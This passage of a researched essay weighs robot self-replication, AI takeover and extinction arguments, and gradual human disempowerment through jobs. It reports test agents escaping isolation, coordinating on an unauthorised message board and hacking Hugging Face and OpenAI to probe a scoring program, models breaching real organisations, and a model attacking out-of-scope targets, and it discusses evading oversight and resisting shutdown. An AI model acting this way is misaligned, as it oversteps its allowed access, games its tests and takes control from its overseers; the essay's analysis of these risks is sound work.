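Production has nonetheless grown quickly. The August rate was about ten times the second-quarter rate, according to KultureGeek's *Tesla produit des centaines de robots Optimus par semaine*. Tesla has also installed most of a line in Fremont, California, designed to build a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. If "several hundred" a week means 500, production would have to grow another 40-fold to reach that rate. Musk expects a slow start and does not plan to deliver robots to outside customers until around the end of 2027.

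Optimus is far from being able to copy itself. Its hands and forearms contain more than 100 small parts, including screws, which people at the factory still have to fit because automatic equipment can't align some of them precisely enough. Some finished robots go straight back for more work. Tesla has asked employees to wear sensor suits so that the robots can learn from their movements, and KultureGeek reports that some objected or refused because they believed they were training their replacements.

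### Robots building robots

The argument for expecting a much faster increase is that robots, unlike most products, could make more of themselves. Once robots can build robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations needed to produce them, each addition to the workforce helps it grow faster. The number of robots then grows exponentially until some necessary resource runs out. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, call this *the industrial explosion*.

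In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill divide the process into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines that can reproduce without people take over, and eventually AI builds things atom by atom. The two discuss a case for an industrial economy that could double every week, which would presumably require technology far beyond today's robots.

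A simple calculation shows why the doubling time is so uncertain. Suppose a $24,000 robot works 6,000 hours a year and its work is worth $10 an hour. It produces $60,000 of value a year, enough to pay for another robot in about five months. But if each robot also requires $100,000 of factories, mines and power stations, doubling costs $124,000 per robot and takes about two years. Both estimates assume the robot can do $10 worth of work an hour, which few humanoids can do today.

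The world should have roughly 100,000 humanoid robots by early 2027 if makers ship 60,000 in 2026, as TechNode's figures project, and shipments keep growing. Reaching a billion would then take about 13 more doublings.

| Time per doubling | Robots at the end of 2030 | Robots at the end of 2036 | One billion reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 26 million | Over 1 billion | 2033 |
| 1 year | 1.6 million | 100 million | 2040 |
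| 2 years | 400,000 | 3.2 million | 2053 |

Current forecasts put growth at a little less than one doubling a year. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) projects shipments of just over 510,000 robots in 2030. If shipments rose smoothly from 60,000 to that level, makers would have shipped a little over 1.1 million in total by the end of the decade. This growth is not the start of an industrial explosion, because people are building the robots with investors' money and the pace depends on how much customers and investors are willing to spend. That spending could fall sharply if the robots disappoint.

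A billion may also be far more than the machines would need. If Cotra's guess is right and sustaining today's AI takes, say, 30 million people, then 10 million robots might be enough, provided they were as capable as people and worked three times the hours. Growing from 100,000 robots to 10 million takes fewer than seven doublings, so at one doubling a year there would be 10 million by late 2033. The number of robots is therefore a weaker reason to doubt self-sufficiency by 2036 than their limited hands, reliability and range of tasks.

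Not all the work would need humanoids. *Toward deep automation* argues that machines can make more machines without hordes of robots building robots, and calls the idea of humanoids simply replacing factory workers cartoonish. Specialised equipment is usually cheaper and more durable. But Lee argues that this would keep industry dependent on people, because it is often cheapest to have a fixed robot do 95% or 99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest. Industry could then grow enormously and still need people to carry parts to the robots or repair them. He therefore regards the spread of humanoids as the best warning sign that people are becoming dispensable.

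### What could slow the doubling

The supply of every essential input has to grow as fast as the number of robots, or the robots will run short of it. Early doublings can use spare capacity, as when Tesla cleared out a car production line in 46 days to make room for its Optimus robot, but later ones require new mines and factories.

Energy is probably not a serious limit at first. If each robot drew an average of 500 watts, 10 million would need 5 gigawatts, which is a lot but achievable. A billion would need 500 gigawatts, which Musk told Patel is about what the United States uses on average. He said Tesla and SpaceX were working toward making 100 gigawatts of solar panels a year. At the 25% average output that Patel assumed for solar, a year's production would power about 50 million robots, with nothing left for data centres or robot factories.

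Connecting all this to the grid takes time. Musk said a utility can spend a year just studying whether it can connect a large new customer. His AI company, xAI, built its own gas power plant instead. It ran into permit problems in Tennessee, which it solved by going across the state line into Mississippi. A determined government could remove permit requirements, and they would not exist if there were no people, but building a transformer would still take just as long.

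Among minerals, the immediate worry is rare-earth magnets, which make small motors powerful enough for a robot's joints. China dominates their production, and *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) lists limits on Chinese supplies among the Optimus project's unsolved problems. If each robot needed three kilograms of magnets, 10 million robots would need 30,000 tonnes and a billion would need 3 million. World production is a few hundred thousand tonnes a year, so supplying 10 million robots is manageable, but supplying a billion would take roughly a decade of current output. Engineers could design motors that use less of these metals, though the motors would be heavier or weaker.

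Chip production is harder to expand quickly. Each robot needs a processor and memory to run its AI, so robot makers compete with data centres, which buy from the same few companies. A new fab typically takes two to four years to build and equip, and ASML's lithography machines have long waiting lists. Tesla is building its own fab in Austin, Texas, and plans to start commissioning the equipment in 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). Until chip output can double in six months, the robot population can keep doubling that fast only if robot makers take chips from other customers.

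AI could speed up much of this by directing human labour. Cotra and Lee discuss an arrangement in which people wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI tells each of them exactly what to do. An untrained worker could then repair a machine that today requires a specialist, and the AI could use the labour of millions of people without waiting for robots. A reply to *The industrial explosion* relays David Manheim's objection that the article may greatly underestimate this effect, because the best workers may be many times better than the average one and AI could bring others up to their level.

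This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a shortage of robots would stop industry from growing. But it would not speed up chemical reactions or the setting of concrete, and AI would still depend on workers who could walk out. Lee thinks a society run this way could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost. AI might therefore come to manage most physical work long before it could survive without people.

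AI might also be able to keep itself running without today's kind of robot. Cotra suggests that a superintelligence might direct laboratory work to create small, self-replicating, partly biological machines that need no fabs or magnets, so none of the figures above would apply to them. She thinks it is hard to justify calling this very unlikely. Lee accepts that sufficiently smart AI would probably find a way eventually, but thinks it might take decades of development.

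### Prospects for 2030 and 2036

Machines seem very unlikely to be self-sufficient by 2030. Industry forecasts imply only about a million humanoid robots by then, even if none break down, and the work they would have to take over is now done by tens of millions of people. Tesla doesn't expect to solve its robots' problems with hands and durability until late 2027, and Musk usually misses his target dates. Even if Tesla meets this one, only three years would remain to put robots into mines, power stations and fabs worldwide. Only a superintelligence that quickly invented a different kind of machine could shorten this schedule.

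Experts disagree widely about whether AI could sustain itself without people by 2036. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He bases this partly on his experience with simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he watched delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The robot company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not widespread.

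Cotra's date is arithmetically possible. If durable, general-purpose robots were on sale by 2030 and their number doubled every year from about a million, there would be about 70 million by the end of 2036. But robots would also have to learn the thousands of obscure jobs involved in making a working chip, and their owners would have to trust them with all of those jobs within a few years. Cotra expects companies in the AI supply chain to adopt automation within a couple of years after it becomes capable enough. That is plausible for AI companies and perhaps for fabs, but less so for copper mines or manufacturers of electrical transformers. Self-sufficiency by 2036 therefore seems less likely than not, though Lee's estimate of under 10% even by 2046 makes little allowance for AI speeding up robotics research.

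Partial independence will come sooner, and it could matter almost as much. An AI population that needed 10 million people would be vulnerable to a strike. If it needed only a few thousand, Cotra points out, it might get by with willing or coerced workers.

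## Could AI systems seize control or kill everyone within ten years?

No AI system in use today could take control of society from people, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would first have to do much better: plan over long periods without help, hide its actions, evade oversight, gain access to real-world systems and resist attempts to shut it down. AI agents did some of these things on a small scale in 2026. A takeover by 2036 is therefore possible, but its likelihood depends on what advanced AI would aim for and whether people could stop it, both of which are disputed. Killing everyone would be harder than taking power and would probably take longer.

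### The argument for expecting a takeover

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most confident version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. They don't say when this would happen. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more tentative case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which treats each step as a separate claim that could be false.

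Companies have strong reasons to build capable systems that pursue goals, because an assistant that can plan a project, carry it out and try another way when something fails is worth more than one that only answers questions. Carlsmith focuses on systems that can do this in fields that bring power, such as science, hacking and persuasion, and that understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people.

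Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human player, needs no feelings to do so, and anyone who predicts that it will play to win will be right. Yudkowsky and Soares say that whether it "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary". The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that much of their argument makes sense only if AI becomes conscious, because whether a system really wants something affects what it will do. But the chess example suggests that the range of actions a system considers matters more than whether it is conscious. Stockfish will never try to stop its owner from closing the program, because it considers only chess moves. An agent working on a company's network can consider far more actions.

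Such a system could have goals its makers didn't intend, because training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. Once people knew enough chemistry, they made sweeteners that satisfy the taste but supply almost no energy. An AI that gained new abilities might also pursue its goals in ways nobody saw in training.

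Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the case for AI doom has no standard version to answer and that nothing seems to count against it. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, so they are defending their own business. They still have a point about evidence. Today's chatbots usually understand what people mean and do it, and a theory that ignored this while counting every failure as confirmation would be untestable. But a system can understand an instruction without caring about it, and one that knew it was being tested would have a reason to behave well whatever its goals were. Good behaviour is therefore some evidence of good goals, but weaker evidence when the system can tell it is being tested.

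Power would probably help an AI system achieve its goals, whatever they are. So would staying switched on. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. This is why people who fear AI don't think it would have to hate us to be dangerous, as Singal explains in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. Their usual example is the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary system that turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips.

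This claim is most convincing for goals with no natural end. Running the world would do little to help a system finish a tax return by Friday. But companies also want agents that can run a business or a research programme for years, and those goals are much more open-ended.

People would also have to miss the danger or fail to act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs after launch. Developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to take over, and the methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough. If AI improves gradually, weaker systems will probably misbehave first and give some warning. The warning helps only if companies and governments respond, and a company may not slow down if it expects a rival to overtake it.

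### Pinker's objections and Alexander's replies

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks most of these scenarios are "preposterous". The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, as Pinker notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates a spectator sport, and set out his arguments in writing. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

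Pinker argues that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to dull people to clever people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observing it and running experiments.

Alexander answers that he needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent" in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. If each generation is better than the last, a later one will eventually surpass people unless progress stops first, and he sees no compelling reason for it to stop just short of human level. He cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores across many benchmarks. The models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make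 the best political forecasts. Alexander accepts that AI is still worse than people at some things, but expects it to overtake them there too if it keeps improving.

He also lists Pinker's past doubts. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making mistakes like miscounting trophies on a table, but GPT-4 soon got such questions right. Pinker now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't expect companies to release them so recklessly, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*.

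Alexander is right that the complexity of intelligence doesn't put a ceiling on it. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to answer, because even an AI with better models would have to build prototypes of a new kind of machine and wait for results, and people might notice. This would probably delay a takeover more than prevent it, but a delay matters when the question is about the next ten years. The need for experiments would be a smaller obstacle to hacking or persuasion, where a system can try something and see the result within minutes.

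*Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"* is a correspondence between Hanania and Pinker that grew out of Hanania's article on diminishing returns to intelligence. If those returns diminish quickly, a system much cleverer than any person might be only slightly better at achieving its goals. Quickly diminishing returns seem plausible for predicting chaotic events, such as the weather months ahead, but less plausible for finding weaknesses in software, where AI has recently improved very quickly.

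Pinker also objects, IT之家 reports, that the paperclip story confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate and assumes that a system would pursue one goal fanatically. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that animals evolved the urge to dominate because it helped them survive and reproduce, whereas AI did not evolve and has no such urge.

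This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence alone makes a creature want to rule, but it doesn't address Russell's coffee example, in which the robot protects itself only because it has a job to do. AI could also pick up the urge to rule from people. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk raises the possibility that models learn how to behave from the science fiction in their training data, which is full of machines that take over the world.

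Pinker's point about single-minded goals is stronger. A system with many goals, including people's welfare, might still seize power to achieve the others, but it would have a reason to leave people alive. Giving AI several goals might therefore do more to prevent extinction than to prevent disempowerment.

LeCun's other main argument is about how soon AI could become dangerous. He calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If he is right, a takeover by 2036 would require someone to find a better approach and develop it within a few years. Progress in language models since 2022 makes his view less likely than it once seemed. But they are weak at choosing research directions and planning experiments, which is the sort of limitation he would expect.

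Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk that he considers extinction by AI about as likely as hostile aliens landing tomorrow. He says the fear comes mainly from films and science fiction. That may explain why it is so familiar, but it doesn't show that it is wrong. Unlike an alien landing, advanced AI is something people are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to bring about.

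Pinker worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper restraints, and wants careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. Both men could support many of the same measures, at least until they became burdensome enough to delay the technology.

### What AI agents did in 2026

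The best-documented case of AI agents exceeding their instructions is the July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment designed to isolate them from one another. The agents escaped, broke into Hugging Face and, as Singal recounts, hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

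METR thought the agents were trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (the title refers to the "probability of doom") sees little evidence that they acted of their own volition. Whether they did depends on what volition means. No one told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they apparently did it because it would help them with the test. This is a very mild form of the behaviour that the argument about power predicts. But an agent that breaks rules to get a better score is still far from one that plans for lasting control over people.

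Hugging Face, the victim, also noticed the agents' attack before OpenAI did. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that something had happened, and concluded only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. Chin and colleagues list late information as one way people lose control, because nobody can intervene in time if they learn of the damage afterward. In this case the delay was short enough for OpenAI to contain the agents. A system trying to take over would have much more reason to choose targets that wouldn't notice.

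On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly, so these breaches are weaker evidence about the models' motives than the Hugging Face attack. According to Breakthrough Journal, people who debunk such reports usually blame poor programming, careless security or both. That explanation fits Anthropic's mistake but offers little reassurance, because people might also fail to stop a more dangerous system through careless security.

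The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, more than four times the 6.3% rate of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The newer model may have been more willing to overstep or better at finishing what it started, and completion rates alone can't distinguish the two.

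OpenAI responded to these problems by pausing some training and shelving a planned release. The incidents make it harder to argue that AI agents only do what people ask, and they show that large numbers of agents can cooperate without permission. They don't show that any system can stay in power once people try to remove it, and that part of a takeover remains almost entirely untested.

### Estimating the probability of a takeover

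Carlsmith turned the argument into a probability by estimating how likely each of six claims about the period up to 2070 was, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Carlsmith's estimate | Chance that this and all earlier claims are true |
|---|---|---|
| People can build the systems he describes at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
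| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| This destroys humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5% |

He later raised his total to more than 10%. The total depends heavily on the individual estimates. Six claims at 80% each multiply to about 26%, but at 50% each they multiply to only 1.6%. Two people who disagree moderately about every step can therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of nearly 17.

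Multiplying probabilities can also make an outcome look much less likely than it is. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived three stages is probably popular enough to have a better than even chance at the fourth.

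The same could be true of AI. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be very hard or fairly easy. If it is hard, each of the six claims has a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each claim then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those six chances gives 1.6%. The correct answer is about 27%, because all six claims would have a 53% chance of being true together if alignment were hard.

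Carlsmith's method allows for this in principle, since each of his estimates assumes that the previous claims are true. But this is hard in practice. To estimate the fifth claim, he has to imagine a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage and judge how competent its people are likely to be.

His total also covers only one route to disaster. Three independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a combined chance of about 14%. A pessimist could instead list six things that must go right for people to stay in control. If each had an 80% chance, the chance of keeping control would be only 26%. Listing steps helps show where two people disagree, but the total depends heavily on which steps are chosen.

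Some researchers give much higher figures for the near term. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, and that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called this "not unreasonable". The article argues that the public accepts such numbers too readily because they come from people who build the technology. Expertise in building AI is relevant to some parts of such an estimate, such as how hard it is to control a model's goals, but much less to others, such as how governments or armies would respond.

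Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) describes how, before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. They trusted the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a trained AI will have, so estimates of the risk of an AI takeover are closer to informed guesses.

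Carlsmith's figures need adjusting for a ten-year question. Everything has to happen by 2036 instead of 2070, which lowers the overall probability, but AI has improved so much since 2022 that his first claim now looks considerably more likely. His fifth claim also requires only that people lose power, which could happen without anyone trying to kill them all.

### From taking power to killing everyone

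Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation that works on national security, examined extinction separately in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample. The Sociable lists three scenarios they considered: nuclear war, engineered diseases and malicious changes to the climate. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem to him more tangible concerns than AI doom.

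ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that human extinction would be extremely difficult to cause, but not impossible. It describes nuclear war and climate change as unlikely causes and pandemics as a bigger threat. The main obstacle is that people are numerous and live almost everywhere. Even a disaster that killed 99.99% of them would leave about 800,000 alive.

The RAND researchers thought an AI would need to do four things to overcome this: aim at extinction, control important physical systems, persuade or trick people into helping while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human maintenance. Machines probably won't be able to do the last of these by 2036.

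Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the first requirement, since they expect people to die as a side effect of whatever a superintelligence is trying to do. They would also say that RAND's failure to find an easy route proves little, just as a chess beginner can't predict Stockfish's moves but can be sure of losing to it. The comparison is a fair warning against overconfidence, but Stockfish starts with as many pieces as its opponent and can start moving them immediately, while an AI would begin with almost no factories or weapons of its own. RAND's work is most useful for showing how much physical work an AI would have to do to cause extinction, and therefore how many chances people would have to notice and respond.

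An AI takeover is only one of the ways AI could lead to mass death. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts disasters that kill all or almost all humans into five categories by who, if anyone, intends to kill. AI itself intends the killing in only one of them. In another, nobody does, and people might starve because a machine economy has taken over their farmland. In the other three, the intent is a state's, an institution's or a small group's. Two countries might give drone fleets automatic orders to retaliate, and a small border violation could then set off a war that neither government can stop. Robotics companies might fight their own governments, and one company might resort to a biological weapon. A small group that wants humanity dead might use AI to plan an attack.

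States, companies and small groups could all do this with perfectly aligned AI, so Carlsmith's total leaves these disasters out. This is a strong reason to think the overall risk from AI is higher than the risk of a takeover. However, Critch and Tsimerman count the deaths of almost all humans as omnicide, so a war that left eight million survivors would count as omnicide but not as extinction. Their work is consistent with RAND's conclusion that extinction is very hard to bring about.

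Some of their stories also depend on robotics advancing much faster than seems likely. In the one about robotics companies, humanoid robots can do almost any human job by 2027, and by 2029 robots mine and manufacture enough to keep producing more robots. The drone war requires much less progress in robotics, because people could still run the mines and factories while software controlled the weapons. Such a war could plausibly happen before 2036, although it would probably leave survivors.

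*AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast that Alexander co-wrote, has a similar problem with its dates. Pinker quotes one of its two endings, in which a superintelligence fills the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels and then, in mid-2030, kills nearly everyone because people are in its way. By that point in the scenario, the superintelligence has an industrial economy that works without people, which is very unlikely to exist by 2030.

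Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which AI itself does the killing. Two AI systems win a war with the help of human allies and keep the survivors comfortable and entertained. The systems exterminate the survivors only after secretly building enough robots to do without people. If a takeover happened in the early 2030s, the AI would probably have to keep tens of millions of people alive and working for years.

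## Could people be displaced gradually, without an attack?

People could lose power to AI without any system attacking them. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them, and AI could remove much of that need. This would not require superintelligence, hostile machines or robots that can keep running without us. There is little sign of this happening so far. Employers are hiring fewer young people for some office jobs, but economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

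### Why it matters that institutions need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people keep institutions on their side in two ways. They do it openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and without trying, because no economy, state or culture has ever been able to run without them. A government that let its population starve, for example, would soon have no soldiers or taxpayers. AI could gradually end this dependence through decisions that each look sensible, and votes and purchases might be too weak to make up for the lost influence.

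Companies pay wages because they need work done, and they make products such as shoes because people with wages buy them. If AI does the work, most households lose their main income and, with it, much of their influence over what companies make.

People could get richer and still lose influence. Suppose households do 70% of all spending today. If the economy grew tenfold and their share fell to 10%, they would spend about 40% more than they do now, but companies and governments would spend 30 times as much as before. Households could buy more clothes and software, but they would struggle to get land or electricity that companies also wanted for data centres.

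The state depends on people even more directly. In *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), an essay that gives his own views and not his employer's, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues that rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to use force, and taxes on ordinary people's work to pay for them. All of these people had to cooperate. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in Moscow in August 1991, it collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the parliament. Armed drones would not refuse such an order unless somebody had designed them to. A government that got its money from data centres could also pay for the drones without needing much from its citizens.

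Ball concludes that the public may end up with little or no say in how society works, even while elections carry on as usual. His title comes from James Madison, who doubted that written limits on power would hold by themselves. Like Madison, Ball proposes setting powerful groups against one another so that none can dominate.

But his history leaves out people who weren't protected even though their labour was needed, such as slaves and those who worked under Stalin. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse to cooperate, and many populations couldn't. AI would therefore weaken a protection that was already incomplete.

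Countries that live off oil give some idea of what happens when a state doesn't need its people's work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and blames their governments' lack of incentive for the "abject poverty" of most of their citizens. That description is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are fairly well off but can't vote out their rulers. These two countries are better examples of comfortable disempowerment than of poverty. Norway is an exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. But Norway has always needed its workers, so it doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if the state no longer did.

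The risk to culture is harder to describe precisely. Until recently, every song, religion and political idea needed people to invent it, remember it and pass it on, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out. AI can now write and recommend things too, and AI systems could eventually do this largely for each other. How well something spreads would then depend less on whether it benefits people.

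*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment begins in culture, because people get the values they use to govern everything else from it. It cites social media as proof that algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the evidence is weaker than that. In an experiment that Guess and colleagues published in 2023, Facebook and Instagram users were given a chronological feed instead of an algorithmic one for three months around the 2020 US election, and their political attitudes hardly changed. Chatbots that people confide in every day may have more influence than a feed does, but nobody has yet shown an effect on the scale that *Memetic Capture* describes.

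If people lost influence in one area, they would find it harder to keep in others. A company that earns more by replacing its staff can spend more on lobbying against limits on automation. As the government collects less tax from wages, it comes to rely on that company's taxes and hesitates to offend the company. Voters who object may get most of their news and advice from AI that the same company runs. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could lose their influence irreversibly through such a process.

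Gradual displacement might start with office workers who let AI make their decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. A manager who accepts most of a chatbot's judgements may get more done than one who thinks each of them through, and may win the promotion even if she wouldn't have reached the same judgements herself.

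Depending on AI is very different from losing power to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a sensible test, under which disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights depends on it every minute, but the council can still cancel the contract. Chin and colleagues similarly distinguish levels of control and point out that people can lose a minor one without losing those above it. The danger comes when the council can no longer cancel because nobody on its staff remembers how to run the lights and every other supplier uses the same AI.

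### What has happened to jobs so far

The most closely watched figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers each month. The paper found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in its sample rose about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks that a language model could do or help with.

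Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, while it rose about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore employ 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of this widely quoted 19% reflects growth in the other occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

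Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they haven't shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT.

Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77), so a study that looks only at AI may pick up the effect of remote work. Taken separately, high exposure to either one predicted a fall of about five percentage points in junior workers' share of new hires by 2025. When the paper estimated both effects together, the remote-work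 effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and often disappeared. The paper's explanation is that juniors are harder to supervise and train from a distance, so companies prefer people who already know the job.

The timing also counts against AI as the cause. Junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, the Harvard economist David Deming told OPB in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post in Deming's newsletter Forked Lightning, suggests that remote work, another possible cause, may have made it easier for companies to hand junior work to AI by splitting it into separate tasks that reached people through a screen.

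Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap persists after they control for remote work, partly using Lambert and Schindler's data. Lambert and Schindler also measured something different, the junior share of hiring up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the number of young people in work up to mid-2026, when AI was considerably better. Remote work wouldn't obviously explain why the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and absent where they mostly use it to help.

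More recently, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect in official survey data for June, July and August 2026 and didn't find it. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either. These results are reassuring about mass unemployment but less informative about exposed occupations, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed.

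Other countries' figures are mixed as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a Danish study that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. South Korea had 285,000 fewer 15- to 29-year-olds in work in June 2026 than four years earlier, and 94% of the loss was in industries highly exposed to AI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First*. Employment among Koreans in their 50s rose by 230,000 over the same period. South Korea's young population is shrinking, so part of the decline would have happened without AI, but that doesn't explain why the losses were so concentrated in highly exposed industries.

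AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, beyond any effect of remote work. The effect in these figures is small compared with the whole economy and does not yet amount to economic replacement. But junior jobs matter for people keeping control in the long run, because people learn to do senior jobs by doing junior ones. If companies stop training junior accountants now, by the 2040s they may have few people who can tell whether an AI has done the accounts correctly.

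Junior jobs look safer when the work calls for judgement and knowledge of the context. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) found in an experiment that managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone for such work. AI can take over the routine part of a junior job first, but doing that part is often how a beginner becomes useful enough to be worth training.

### Is adoption too slow to matter?

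Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that after a method is invented, developers still have to turn it into reliable products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work and rules. The last steps depend on how quickly people and institutions can adapt, however fast the technology improves. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades too, with more and more people working to direct and check it.

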